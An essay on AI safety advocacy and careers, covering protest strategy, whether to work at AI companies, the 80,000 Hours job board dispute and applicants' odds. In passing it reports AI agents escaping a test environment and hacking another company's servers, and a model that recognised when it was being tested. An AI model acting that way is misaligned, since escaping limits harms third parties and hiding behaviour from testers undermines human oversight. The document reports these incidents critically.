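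To avoid another small crowd, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute will hold a march on Washington only if 100,000 people promise to come, so signers needn't worry about turning up alone. In September 2026, Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451* recommended signing the pledge and joining PauseAI. It also noted that PauseAI's global and American organisations had recently split acrimoniously, so Americans who want to join must choose between them.

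### How broad should the movement be?

Transformer argues that AI safety needs far more ordinary people, whom insiders call "normies", and that it will have to start from their existing worries, such as losing their jobs, cyberattacks and mass surveillance. Transformer thinks these concerns could help get existential risk into legislation, though insiders feared they would push it out. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First said that people who care about immediate problems may still "believe in Skynet", the AI that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films.

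Whether a broad coalition reduces the risk of catastrophe depends on what it asks for. Independent audits and whistleblower protections would reduce that risk and also appeal to office workers worried about AI. A county's ban on a data centre may please residents, but the company may build it elsewhere. A broad movement could spend years winning popular measures like this that do little to reduce the risk.

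Wiblin gives letter-writers almost the opposite advice. He writes that anyone whose main fear is human extinction or bioweapons should say so directly, to avoid being lumped in with broader concerns about AI. This keeps the message accurate but may also keep the movement small. Still, a campaign can let members speak honestly about different fears as long as they agree on what to ask for.

Even specialists sometimes get the facts wrong. Wiblin suggests telling politicians that more than a thousand of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and hacked into another company's servers. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents had been exchanging messages and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Seven hundred is alarming enough, and exaggerating the number gives opponents an easy way to change the subject.

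A large movement might also turn AI into a partisan issue, as Watney fears, though this hasn't happened so far. Wiblin reports that four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development, and several Republican senators have led efforts to regulate. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both support tighter limits, which makes the cause harder to assign to one party. But President Trump opposes binding rules, and a movement that grows mainly by recruiting his opponents could quickly lose its bipartisan support.

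The most serious worry is violence. On 10 April 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Police arrested a 20-year-old man who had written about existential risk and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's online chat. PauseAI condemned the attack and all forms of violence, intimidation and harassment. Many people online with no connection to AI safety cheered the attack.

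Transformer suggests that the attack may have been a foreseeable result of raising the alarm before building a movement that could turn fear into political action. This is possible, but the case is poor evidence for it, because the suspect had reportedly already found a group with peaceful things to do. Telling more people that AI may kill everyone will presumably reach a few more who are dangerous, but campaigners can make violence less likely by condemning it before it happens, reporting threats and never describing a company's staff as murderers. Staying silent would not remove the danger, because the companies' leaders also talk publicly about the risk of catastrophe.

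### Has any of it worked?

Public opinion has turned against AI. In an NBC News poll from early 2026, AI had a worse net rating than ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. By November, 67% of Americans thought AI was advancing too fast and 2% too slowly. Wiblin guesses that AI was the fourth or fifth most important cause of the voter backlash in that month's elections. The campaigners' contribution is much harder to judge, because people were also using the products, worrying about their jobs and reading about AI agents that broke into other companies' computers.

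It is also hard to show that campaigning caused the companies' change of tone. Protesters asked for a conditional pause in March, and by September the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI had endorsed "pacing the frontier", or slowing the most advanced development. The summer's hacking incidents are a more obvious cause than a small protest.

The effect of criticism is easiest to trace when it targets a single decision. In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies* (3 November 2026), Wiblin argued that scrutinising AI companies had become a real job. He wanted more investigative journalists, experts who can explain what a company has done wrong, advocates who publicise it, and employees who object. The Midas Project already does some of this work from outside the companies.

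Wiblin's main example was a federal bill that Anthropic had drafted and circulated privately. Under the bill, only the Commerce Secretary could have sought an order to stop a company training a dangerous model. The Secretary would have had to persuade a single court in Washington that the danger was imminent, and the order would have expired after 45 days. The bill would also have overridden most of the leading state laws on AI safety. Wiblin understood why Anthropic might not want to give the Trump administration broad powers over it, but thought the bill could at least have let state attorneys general go to the same court.

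After the draft leaked, critics attacked it fiercely online. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admitted that the company could have handled it better, and Anthropic said it would rewrite the part that overrides state laws. At the time of Wiblin's post, the company was offering to let states set standards for evaluators and regulate kill switches, but not halt the training or release of a model. The critics had won a concession within weeks, though not on the point that mattered most to Wiblin. They succeeded because they had read the bill closely enough to identify which clauses were wrong, which takes more skill than expressing outrage.

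Wiblin thinks this kind of pressure works because many employees want to do the right thing and companies are afraid of losing them. If so, it works best on companies whose staff care about safety. OpenAI responded to criticism of its three firings by referring to a larger breach of trust, which it would not fully specify. A company that has already lost its most worried employees has less to fear from critics, so scrutiny may have less effect on the most reckless developers than on others.

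## Should people who are not researchers work at AI companies?

Wiblin's claim that AI companies are afraid of losing their staff matters only if some of those staff care about safety. But anyone who joins a company to be one of those people also has to do the job, and the work may help the company build dangerous AI sooner. Which effect is larger depends a great deal on the job.

### From security to product

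Security jobs are the easiest of these to justify. Security engineers stop thieves from copying a company's models, and since OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers in July 2026, they have also had to worry about what the models themselves do. Although good security also protects a company's commercial lead, some of the companies' critics object only weakly to these jobs.

Policy staff help write a company's safety rules and tell governments which laws the company wants. 80,000 Hours thought in 2023 that companies often had too few people to work out what to lobby for, and guessed that many would lobby for things that reduce the risk. Anthropic's draft federal bill is a discouraging example. In *AI #191*, thezvi called it similar to the FRONTIER Act, another AI bill, but weaker. A policy employee who agreed with thezvi could have argued for a stronger draft, but she might also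 have had to spend the autumn defending this one.

Communications staff can explain the risks honestly or help the company play them down. They can't do much about a decision that outsiders understand and dislike. Amodei blamed the trouble over the bill on communication, but Wiblin thought the company and its critics really disagreed about who should be able to stop a dangerous project.

Recruiters and operations staff help other employees achieve more, including those who make models more powerful. A recruiter who finds ten engineers may speed up the company more than any one of them does, but a recruiter who fills ten safety posts could do a lot of good. Effective altruists are an obvious group to recruit from. Nearly 30 Anthropic employees registered for an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in early 2026, and Transformer reported that three of them were recruiters.

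Product staff turn models into things that customers pay for, and the revenue helps fund the next model. Of the six jobs, product work is the hardest to justify by its direct effects.

### The case for joining

80,000 Hours argued in 2023 that a leading but careful AI project could be a huge force for good. Such a project needs employees who notice when it is getting careless. Employees hear about plans before outsiders do, can object while a plan is still easy to change, and know whom to persuade.

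The second argument for working at an AI company is the experience it provides. 80,000 Hours described the companies as fast-growing and full of high-performing teams, where a newcomer could learn how to get things done, make good contacts and add a respected name to her CV. This argument is stronger for generalists now than it was then, because safety organisations say they are short of experienced managers who understand AI. Someone who has run operations at an AI company for three years might be just what they want, if she will take the pay cut and there is still time. She can also donate from her salary and shares, though so many of her colleagues plan to donate that another donor adds less than before.

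Finally, an employee who is not a researcher might have a say in a crisis. Wiblin expects that companies will often face crises too urgent to wait for governments to act. Objections from staff, and the public outrage that follows if they speak out, may then be the only quick check on a company.

### The case for staying out

Even a tiny gain in speed could do serious harm, so it isn't enough to say that one product manager can't make much difference. Suppose a company has 5,000 staff who contribute equally to its progress, and that delaying its work by a year would cut the chance of human extinction by one percentage point. Each employee's year of work then raises that chance by two in a million, which is equivalent to 16,000 expected deaths in a population of eight billion. These figures are invented, and the real effect would be smaller because rivals would carry on. By the same arithmetic,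 someone who makes the company very slightly safer could do a lot of good.

80,000 Hours guessed in 2023 that slower progress would be better, other things being equal, but said speed might sometimes help. Careful companies that move fast might keep less careful ones out of the field, and if computer chips kept accumulating during a delay, progress afterwards might be more sudden. A critic who writes as Remmelt replied that each leading company could use the first argument against the others, and asked whether ChatGPT had stopped Google from starting new projects. He also thought the companies' orders were driving chip production, so a slowdown would reduce the stockpile too.

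Remmelt's argument is stronger in the first exchange. In *The Singularity Paradox*, Alberto describes a chain in which people founded OpenAI to stop DeepMind from winning, Anthropic to stop OpenAI, and xAI to stop Anthropic. Even if each group thought it was the careful one, the result was still four companies racing. The argument about chips is harder to settle because other industries buy chips too.

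Another concern is that employees who worry about AI risk make a company look responsible. Remmelt thought companies could use this to attract more idealistic engineers and to avoid stricter laws. A well-known safety advocate who becomes head of policy gives a company much more credibility than a payroll clerk, who adds very little.

The job may also change what the employee believes. One commenter pointed out that companies can pay people millions and surround them every week with others who earn millions and think their work is safe. Brooks had a similar fear about Jason Trigg, but Trigg's colleagues at the trading firm had no stake in what he thought about malaria, while an AI company's staff have good reason to care whether a colleague thinks they are endangering the world. Someone who becomes less worried after joining may be right, because she has seen evidence that outsiders haven't,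 but neither she nor her friends can easily tell whether she changed her mind because of that evidence or because of her pay and colleagues.

Defenders of working at AI companies can answer that many employees stay worried about the risks. Alberto divides the people building AI into those who would rather do anything else but think AI will kill us without them, and those who can think of nothing they would rather do. The first group suggests that money and colleagues don't persuade everyone to stop worrying, although its members are still building AI.

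### Why being replaceable counts both ways

If a company could fill your job within a week with someone just as good, your work would barely speed the company up. This removes the main objection to taking the job, but also most of the reason for taking it, since the useful part of the work would have happened without you too. The remaining reason is anything you would do that the runner-up wouldn't, such as warning colleagues, refusing a dangerous instruction or giving away half your pay.

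In a hypothetical example, a product manager does 50 units of harm by speeding up the company and 10 units of good, while a security engineer does 20 units of harm and 60 of good. Each also does 10 units of good that no replacement would do. The table shows what each adds by taking the job, before subtracting what they could achieve elsewhere.

| Share of the ordinary work that would happen anyway | Product manager | Security engineer |
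|---|---|---|
| 95% | +8 | +12 |
| 75% | 0 | +20 |
| 50% | −10 | +30 |

The product manager does more harm the harder she is to replace, so the usual advice to go where you are unusually good is bad for her, though it is good for the security engineer. When the company can easily replace them, neither does much good or harm. If each could do 15 units of good in another career, neither should take a job in the first row.

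Remmelt said he would rather see less talented people join the companies. This makes sense for product jobs, but a less talented security engineer would make a company easier to steal from.

The table overstates the influence of replaceable employees, because it gives everyone the same 10 units. A company has little reason to listen to someone it can replace in a week, and the people it most wants to keep are often the ones who speed it up most. So an employee can't assume she is easy to replace when estimating her harm but hard to replace when estimating her influence. This problem applies less to security engineers, because the work that makes them valuable to the company also makes its models safer.

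Your effect also depends on where the runner-up goes. If she joins a rival and does the same harm there, your taking the job has given the industry one more worker, so you can't subtract the harm she would have done in your job from your own. In the earlier formula for replaceability, *r* is then as negative as *b*. An experienced AI engineer is quite likely to join a rival, while an office manager is less likely to, because she could work almost anywhere.

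### The dispute over the job board

In May 2023 Remmelt wrote privately to 80,000 Hours about the OpenAI and Anthropic jobs on its board, which included an IT support engineer, a full-stack software engineer, a technical product manager and a "prompt engineer and librarian". The top of the board described its jobs as "Handpicked to help you tackle the world's most pressing problems with your career". Remmelt thought many readers would apply without knowing about the companies' records. 80,000 Hours removed one software job because it looked more focused on AI capabilities than it had in the original posting. Nine months later, with little else changed, Remmelt published his objections on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum.

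Benjamin Hilton of 80,000 Hours replied that working at these companies could be the best career step for some readers, "even in non-safety roles", and that this was the core reason for listing the jobs. He referred critics to his long article, which urged people to take enormous care before joining an organisation that might do great harm. Remmelt answered that someone browsing the job board could click through to the employer without ever seeing the article. Hilton's position was defensible as advice to readers who had weighed the arguments, but the board also reached people who hadn't.

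In *80,000 hours should remove OpenAI from the Job Board* (July 2024), Raymond Arnold, writing as Raemon, called for 80,000 Hours to stop listing OpenAI jobs altogether. OpenAI had promised a fifth of its computing power to its superalignment team, which studied how to control AI much more capable than people. Arnold said the company had provided nowhere near that much before it disbanded the team. OpenAI had also used agreements that barred former staff from criticising it and from revealing that they had signed, so their earlier silence was poor evidence that they had been content.

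Raemon accepted that some people might still do good at OpenAI, but he thought they would need a clear plan and a detailed understanding of the company, which a stranger can't get from a job advertisement. He was less sure that 80,000 Hours should stop advertising jobs at Anthropic.

Conor Barnes, who runs the board, agreed that OpenAI had been manipulative and said he had lost confidence that it would put existential safety first. He had already cut OpenAI's listings to information security and direct safety work, which he kept because he thought people could do important work at an organisation without agreeing with its mission. The listings for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already linked to Hilton's article, and 80,000 Hours reworded its disclaimers after the criticism. One critic called the new wording an improvement but still insufficient.

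The critics also asked what difference a listing makes. Anyone who could do valuable safety research at OpenAI has surely heard of the company, so the listing may mainly encourage people who were hesitating, by suggesting that 80,000 Hours approves. This argument is strong for researchers but weaker for a security engineer at a bank, who may never have considered working on AI risk.

Defenders replied that 80,000 Hours was recommending particular jobs, and that the right person can do good inside an organisation that does harm overall. They argued that leaving out a job because the employer looks bad would make the recommendations less honest. Oliver Habryka, one of the critics, partly agreed, but he thought 80,000 Hours therefore had a duty to be equally frank about the employer. He compared it to a rating agency, which fails if it can't publish bad ratings, and recalled the harm that followed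 when people trusted effective altruists' praise of Bankman-Fried.

Some of this disagreement was about facts. One commenter who thought readers took the listings as endorsements said he would reconsider if a survey found that fewer than 10% did. Raemon and Barnes also disagreed about whether to believe OpenAI's descriptions of its safety teams. Raemon feared that the company would call ordinary product work "alignment", and that outsiders couldn't tell the difference. Barnes didn't expect the descriptions to be straightforward lies, and said he would change his mind if a team's published research stopped matching its description.

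Barnes has since described a stricter policy. The board doesn't list jobs that advance capabilities at the leading AI companies, and he aims to include only jobs that can contribute meaningfully to safety. He asks readers to report any that are about safety in name only. This policy abandons much of what Hilton defended in 2024, when the board still listed product and IT jobs at the companies. It fairly clearly excludes product engineering jobs, but it's less clear whether it excludes a job recruiting for both safety and product teams.

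Barnes also won't list a job he considers harmful in the hope that a reader would do less harm in it than the person who would otherwise be hired, because he thinks that is too morally fraught to propose to a stranger. He also won't list a job that a person would have to do badly to do good. The first rule would exclude MacAskill's case for Sophie working at an oil company, and the second would exclude his suggestion that she might produce less oil. Barnes might make an exception for a job in which the average recruit would make the world worse but a user of the job board would make it better, although he couldn't think of an example.

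### Speaking up from inside

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of the leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to control the pace of automated AI research. They argued that there is not yet a way for all companies and countries to slow down together.

The statement may have encouraged the heads of four companies to endorse the same idea by September, since it showed that many of their staff would support them. But the signatories asked very little of their own employers. Demanding that their own company stop a profitable project would be a much harder test.

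Individual employees are more exposed. According to Wiblin, OpenAI called the three safety researchers it fired that autumn into separate meetings, all at 2pm. The firings could make colleagues more cautious even if they were not a punishment for dissent. 80,000 Hours (2026) also accused Google of introducing clauses that gag its staff.

AI companies don't always act on warnings, even from the people whose job is to give them. OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks after finding that its model Astra was extremely good at hacking. But Astra's safety testers found that the model could tell it was being tested about half the time, and they told OpenAI they couldn't say whether it was safe. The company released it anyway, as Rodriguez recounted. Objections from an office manager would probably have had less influence than the testers' warning.

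An employee can also leave and say why. Jacob Coxon, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote a post accusing AI companies of gambling with people's lives. Alberto reported that the post had 140 million views by the next day. Coxon reached so many people partly because he had been an insider, which is an argument, though an unusual one, for working at an AI company. But planning on such attention is risky, since Alberto says that many others have left the industry for similar reasons without the public hearing about them.

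Claire Zabel, who leads Coefficient Giving's work on projects for a future in which little time remains, thinks most people should now influence AI companies as employees or outside advocates, influence policy that can move very fast, or do safety research that produces useful results quickly. According to Rodriguez, Zabel thinks that for people already at a leading AI company, how they use their voice might matter more than anything else they do there. Rodriguez added that these employees' voice matters only until AI can do their jobs. A month earlier, Wiblin had advised company staff to check whether their current project was their best chance to delay self-improving AI or stop it going wrong, and to move immediately if it wasn't.

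Anthropic's bill shows the promise and limits of this advice. Wiblin asked the company's staff to tell its policy team that the proposal was bad, and thought they would probably get a more reasonable version if they kept up the pressure. But Anthropic had been promoting the bill privately, which made it very hard for insiders to object before the leak. Until then, a worried lobbyist who had read the draft could do more about it than a large group of worried engineers without access to it.

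Zabel's argument is much stronger for that lobbyist than for someone deciding whether to apply. An existing employee has already learned the job and earned some trust, and speaking up may take her little time. In one of Zabel's examples, changing careers takes three months, which leaves nine useful months if only a year remains. A newcomer would spend some of those nine months doing the company's ordinary work before anyone had much reason to listen to her.

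## How likely is an applicant to get one of these jobs?

All the estimates of what someone would achieve in a job assume that they get hired, and most applicants for these jobs are not hired. Yet employers keep saying that they can't find the people they need.

The wider labour market shows the same pattern. Munis reported in *‘It feels challenging to break through’* (2026) that two thirds of recruiters were finding it harder to hire qualified people even though applicant numbers were rising. So AI safety organisations aren't necessarily lying or unusually selective when they reject hundreds of people and then report a shortage.

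### The dispute of 2018 and 2019

When 80,000 Hours corrected its message about talent gaps in November 2018, it warned that a gap may mean most people can't easily help, because the missing skills are rare. A typical hiring process accepts between 1% and 10% of applicants, and an employer three times as keen to hire would still accept only 3–30%. 80,000 Hours encouraged readers to apply if doing so took little effort, but told them to keep a good backup plan and probably not to quit their jobs.

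In early 2019, an anonymous applicant reported in *After one year of applying for EA jobs* that they had applied for 20 positions in twelve months, all in grantmaking, movement-building or work on the long-term future, and had received no offers. The applicant had ranked 16th out of about 6,000 German medical students and published eight peer-reviewed papers while studying. They reached the last stage for about five jobs and dropped out of three other applications partway through.

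The hours they listed add up to almost 300, or more than seven weeks of full-time work. They guessed that the total would double if they included finding the jobs and looking into visas. Employers paid them for their time in only four of the 20 cases.

A commenter who had looked for work in 2018 did better, winning a place after about 100 hours of applications on the Research Scholars Programme at FHI, the Oxford research centre, which had rejected the anonymous applicant after 50 hours' work. But the commenter had also spent between a tenth and half of their available savings on a trip to San Francisco for career advice.

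Getting no offers from twenty applications is more likely than it sounds. The table shows the chance of getting no offers if every application has the same chance of success and the results are independent.

| Chance of an offer each time | After 5 applications | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 82% |
| 3% | 86% | 74% | 54% |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 12% |

An applicant's results with different employers are correlated. If twenty employers all want someone who has managed staff, an applicant who hasn't will probably fail twenty times for the same reason and should expect to fail the next time too, while an applicant who has exactly what they want may succeed on the first try.

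One of the 20 jobs was a research analyst position at Open Philanthropy, probably in the hiring round that Muehlhauser described in *Reflections on Our 2018 Generalist Research Analyst Recruiting* (2019). Open Philanthropy hired five people in that round, though more than a hundred applicants had very strong résumés and seemed committed to its mission. Even among these applicants, fewer than one in twenty got a job.

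Muehlhauser concluded that talent was plentiful but that Open Philanthropy was bad at assessing and using it. Much of the work was new and poorly defined, and there was little training material. Twelve people did a three-month trial, and it usually took about two months to tell whether they suited the job. He suspected that several people he had been unable to take on could excel there in the future.

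On this account, another hundred excellent applicants would hardly have changed how many people Open Philanthropy hired, because it lacked the means to train and assess them. The account also suggests that failing a short written test is weak evidence of how well someone would have done the job.

### The odds now

In *Is EA still 'talent-constrained'?* (2025), Ball said she had applied for about 25 jobs since January. Most had drawn 300 to 400 applicants, and one at Open Philanthropy had drawn over 1,200. Bella, who hires for 80,000 Hours, replied that her five hiring rounds there had each drawn 91 to 137 applicants. If each of those rounds filled one post, the average applicant had slightly less than a 1% chance of being hired.

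A serious applicant's odds are better than average. One commenter was sure that more than 800 of the 1,200 applications were automated or very low effort. If so, the remaining applicants had at least three times the average chance.

Newcomers often hope to become employable through a fellowship, but these are hard to get into as well. In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek cites her own then-unpublished research, which found that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Many programmes also take fewer people than they have room for. Yet many more than 3% of people may get in somewhere, since the same people apply to several programmes. If everyone applied to ten and nobody took more than one place, as many as 30% could get in. None of these sources gives the share of people who find a job in the field within, say, a year of starting to look, which is the figure an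 applicant most needs.

There is some evidence, beyond employers' complaints, that certain jobs are hard to fill. Lauren of Animal Advocacy Careers told Ball that between 2021 and 2024 employers readvertised 18% of the jobs the organization classed as high-impact, compared with 2.5% of the others. These were jobs helping animals, so the figures for AI may differ. The organization also considered skill shortages when deciding which jobs were high-impact, so part of the difference comes from how it classified them.

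### Why employers turn so many people away

At the end of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for MATS Research. He found that organisations had too few senior researchers to supervise newcomers, so they looked for people who needed almost no supervision. They felt they had to avoid hiring mistakes, because a weak recruit would take up the senior researchers' time. Teichman was summarising impressions, mostly about technical research, and had less evidence on policy jobs.

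Conor Barnes of 80,000 Hours gave a similar explanation for other jobs in the comments on Nick's *80,000 Hours says we need more people* (2026). He said that applicants with great credentials often lack the specific skills or knowledge of the field that a job requires, and that organisations may not have enough managers to take on more staff.

Nick replied that when technology companies urgently needed people during the pandemic, they hired quickly and trained those who weren't a perfect fit. He asked why organisations that call their work urgent don't do the same, and why funders don't pay for more managers and training. His point about funding is stronger than his comparison with technology companies. Those companies could survive hiring mistakes, and many later laid off thousands of people, whereas two bad managers could wreck a charity with ten staff. But if organisations can't grow because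 they lack managers, training managers should be among the first things funders pay for.

Personal connections help because they provide evidence that an application can't. Teichman's interviewees gave the most weight to having worked with a candidate themselves, or to a recommendation from a trusted colleague who had. They gave little weight to professors' references, since "every professor says their students are brilliant". Zurek thought connections were the most promising way in for generalists, who have few fellowships to choose from.

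In Open Philanthropy's 2018 round, 90% of the 58 applicants with the best test results had heard about the job from several sources in its existing networks, and none had come through cold outreach. Open Philanthropy graded the tests without knowing whose they were, so favouritism is unlikely to explain this. But Muehlhauser thought one test might have unfairly rewarded people who already knew certain ideas. He also didn't say how many of the weaker applicants had come through the same networks, so we can't tell from the 90% figure how much connections improved anyone's chances.

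Distance makes it harder to form connections, and many applicants would also need a visa. About 40% of all applicants in that round, and 30% of the best 58, would have needed one to work in the United States. One of Zurek's readers complained that most fellowships and jobs are still in the US and Europe, and that the few open to people elsewhere are for technical candidates.

### The grantmaker vacancies of 2026

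When Muehlhauser advertised for AI grantmakers in May 2026, he said he had extended the deadline because of "insufficient applications". The blogger Scott Alexander, who commented on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, had earlier asked Julian Hazell of Coefficient Giving why such jobs were hard to fill when so many bright young people wanted to work for effective altruist charities. Hazell said they needed relatively senior people, with perhaps six or more years' experience.

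Alexander thought advertisements should make this clear, because otherwise thousands of very smart people put a lot of effort into applying and then find that the employer didn't want anyone like them. He said this was the main reason he no longer urged his friends to apply.

Muehlhauser didn't fully agree with Hazell. He accepted that some roles required years of experience, but he named four colleagues, including Hazell, whom he had hired around the time they finished university. Another commenter claimed that all four had been to Harvard or Oxford, and said this was very relevant to other graduates wondering about their chances.

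The four examples show that six years' experience isn't essential, but they don't show what an ordinary graduate's chances are. They also don't show that Coefficient Giving prefers graduates of famous universities. Effective altruism began at Oxford and has long had an active group at Harvard, so students at both had more chances to learn about the field and meet people in it. Separating these explanations would require knowing where the unsuccessful applicants had studied.

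A Forum user called schizoid rentoid later posted what they said was the rejection email for these jobs. In it, Coefficient Giving said it had received over 1,500 applications. If it hired 15 people, about 1% of applicants got a job. The candidates who stood out had previous involvement in AI safety or a related field, made good proposals for grants, and reasoned clearly in a short written assignment.

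An employer can receive 1,500 applications and still find too few people it trusts with $30 million each, so the user's conclusion that the bottleneck was imaginary doesn't follow. But if the email is genuine, the appeal in May gave a poor idea of the competition. Either extending the deadline brought in many more applicants, or Muehlhauser had meant that he had too few good applications, which would have been much less encouraging to a hesitant reader.

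### The appeal of November 2026

On 30 November, in *We need you — yes, you — to pivot to work on AI safety*, Rodriguez asked even people already saving children's lives or protecting animals to apply before Christmas. She said it was extremely painful to ask them to stop that work.

She urged them to hurry, using Zabel's example in which one year remains and changing careers takes three months, leaving nine useful months. If you wait a month, you have only eight, so you lose about 11% of the good you could still do.

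Rodriguez admitted that many people will not succeed and that some will hear nothing back. Her own applications for effective altruist jobs had caused some of the lowest points of her twenties. Her colleagues who advise career changers find that many drop out once they see how much work is involved.

The calculation leaves these people out. Let *p* be the chance that you get a job. You can expect 9*p* useful months if you start now and 8*p* if you start in a month. Waiting still reduces the expected total by a ninth, since *p* cancels out, but the total is smaller. If *p* is 10%, you can expect 0.9 useful months if you start now, and waiting a month reduces that by 0.1 months, or about three days.

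The cost of trying, on the other hand, is the same however small *p* is. Suppose the new job would do *k* times as much good per month as your present one, and the search costs you *c* months of your present work whether or not you succeed. Trying is worthwhile if 9*p*(*k* − 1) is greater than *c*, that is, if

*p* > *c* / (9(*k* − 1))

The table gives the lowest chance of success that would justify the attempt.

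| Good done in the new job, compared with the present one | Search costs one month's work | Search costs three months' work |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times as much | 11% | 33% |
| 5 times as much | 2.8% | 8.3% |
| 10 times as much | 1.2% | 3.7% |

Rodriguez's case is therefore strong for people who do little good in their present job and can apply in the evenings. It is weaker for the people she found it painful to ask, because they give up more while they search and gain less if they succeed. Quitting a job to search is hard to justify with a 1% chance of success, even if the new job would do ten times as much good as the old one.

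Waiting can also be better if you use the time well. If a month's preparation raised your chance of success from 10% to 12%, you could expect 0.96 useful months instead of 0.9. You would break even if your chance rose by one eighth, to 11.25%. Rodriguez recommends taking a course, writing, and building things. A side project can also produce the connections that applicants lack. Rodriguez's colleague Luca had built a platform for matching people with AI safety jobs, and 80,000 Hours hired him after someone who had seen it recommended him.

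The urgency depends on how much time is left. If five years remain instead of one, a month's delay would use up less than 2% of the 57 useful months. Rodriguez addressed people who already think superintelligence might be only a year or two away, but she didn't estimate their chance of getting a job, which matters more to most of them than the time they would lose by waiting until January.

### Who pays for failed applications

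An extra applicant adds little work for an employer at first and may turn out to be the best one. Ngo (2019), in *The career and the community*, pointed out that each organisation therefore has an incentive to encourage as many people as possible to apply. Together, the organisations create the impression that these jobs are the obvious ones to want, which makes the jobs even more competitive and prestigious. If 300 people each spend five hours applying for a job, they use 1,500 hours, or three quarters of a working year, and only one of them gets the job.

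A commenter on Nick's post compared this to a restaurant that advertises its jackfruit tacos all over the city but runs out after fifty customers. Even if the tacos are as good as advertised, people who drove across town and got none won't come back. Another commenter added that applicants also have to keep explaining their interest in slightly different words.

The burden is heaviest for people with little spare time or money. One reader of the same thread had small children in the family, a demanding job and no degree from a top college. The reader wanted to be told if organisations could fill all their posts with recent graduates of elite colleges, to avoid wasting time on applications.

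Ula Zarosa, another commenter, doubted that employers could give such warnings without also putting off the few people they need. Bella had a similar worry, because some excellent candidates lack confidence and rule themselves out. These are good reasons not to tell people to stay away, but they don't justify being vague about the odds. 80,000 Hours suggested in 2018 that employers publish how many people apply for each job and how many they hire. Those figures would help people decide how much time to spend applying.

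Employers can also reduce the time and money applicants lose when they are rejected. *On failing to get EA jobs* (2024) recommends starting with a short form and asking for more work only from people who get further, since an employer that plans to reject 90% of applicants in the first round shouldn't ask them all for hours of work. Open Philanthropy paid for its work tests in 2018 and gave three months' severance pay to people it didn't hire after the trial. Zurek suggests that when fellowships have no room for a promising applicant, they let that person go straight to the interview stage at another programme. One of Nick's readers supported closing applications after the first 70 or so, but that would favour people who hear about jobs early, who tend to have connections.

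### Work outside the movement's organisations

Ngo, who works on AI safety, thought that most effective altruists should spend the first few years of their careers elsewhere, where they could gain skills, credentials and contacts and find out what they were good at. He guessed that a new graduate takes between six months and two years to become a net benefit to an employer, and that a few years of outside experience might make someone more than ten times as useful. He was very uncertain about both figures.

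Whether this is good advice now depends on how much time is left. If someone could either start an AI safety job today or spend three years elsewhere and then be ten times as useful, waiting is better if more than about three years and four months remain. If the outside experience would only double their usefulness, waiting is better only if more than six years remain. Rodriguez thinks next year may be the last that matters, in which case waiting makes no sense even for the tenfold gain. But someone who can't get an AI safety job today loses much less by going elsewhere, and an ordinary employer will train and pay them in the meantime.

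Outside jobs can also be useful in themselves. Under Ball's post, Barnes said that almost all high-impact jobs are outside effective altruist organisations. Bella noted that the 80,000 Hours job board listed 715 jobs at the time and that only 5,000 to 10,000 people considered themselves effective altruists, so most of the jobs couldn't be getting hundreds of applications from them. Ball replied that many other people apply too, and asked whether any of the paid jobs attracted few or no applicants, but Bella had no data from the employers.

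Donating involves no selection process. If the anonymous applicant of 2019 had spent those 300 hours on paid work at $30 an hour, they would have earned $9,000 before tax to donate. The comparison would be very different if one of the applications had succeeded, but someone who has been rejected many times has reason to take it seriously. Almost anyone with spare time can also volunteer, and a useful project can show employers their skills.

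Neither option will appeal to people who feel that only a job counts. The reader with small children already gave money, but sometimes got the impression from effective altruists that a modest earner's donations were hardly worth making. Zarosa thought most effective altruists should earn to give because there were too few jobs, and wanted local groups where donors could meet and feel needed.

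## How well can anyone estimate what one more person is worth?

Suppose you have job offers from an AI safety organisation and a bank. It would help to know how much of the bank's salary you would have to give away to do as much good as you would at the safety organisation. 80,000 Hours tried to find out by asking employers.

### What employers said a recruit was worth

For *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 80,000 Hours surveyed 38 people, mostly at a meeting of effective altruist leaders in Oakland. It asked them how much money would have made up for a typical recent recruit being unavailable to them, or to anyone else, for another three years. For *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), it surveyed 37 people, about two thirds of those invited, and changed the question slightly, so that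 the recruit already worked for them and had to stop for three years.

Many of the jobs were outside research. Typical senior recruits were chief executives and directors of operations or research, and typical junior ones included administrators, events organisers, web developers and research assistants. Between 23 and 27 people answered each question.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
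|---|---|---|---|
| Senior recruit, 2017 | $500,000 | $1 million | $19 million |
| Senior recruit, 2018 | $380,000 | $3 million | $20 million |
| Junior recruit, 2017 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1 million |
| Junior recruit, 2018 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $3.2 million |

In 2018 the answer at the 90th percentile was more than fifty times the answer at the 10th, for both senior and junior staff. Some of this spread is real, since losing a director hurts some organisations much more than others. But 80,000 Hours called the 2017 and 2018 answers very similar, although the median for senior staff had tripled. The averages are even less stable. Leaving out one answer cuts the 2017 average for senior staff from $7.6 million to $3.6 million.

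Other answers suggest that respondents rushed. In 2017 many gave 1/*x* instead of *x* for one of the harder questions. In 2018 three respondents valued one good recruit now as much as two arriving six months later, which implies that one now is worth four arriving in a year.

80,000 Hours also asked in 2018 how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone who could get a particular kind of job. The median answer was $2.5 million for both a technical safety researcher and a senior security official working on AI in the US government. This is encouraging for people who aren't researchers, but only 18 people answered, and they may have had very different ideas of what Open Philanthropy would otherwise do with the money.

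The published results of the 2019 survey, which had 33 respondents, gave ratings of how short each organisation was of money and people instead of dollar values. The other constraint respondents mentioned most often was their limited capacity to manage and train newcomers. This helps explain how an organisation could value its last recruit at $1 million and still be slow to look for another.

### Why the figures were so high

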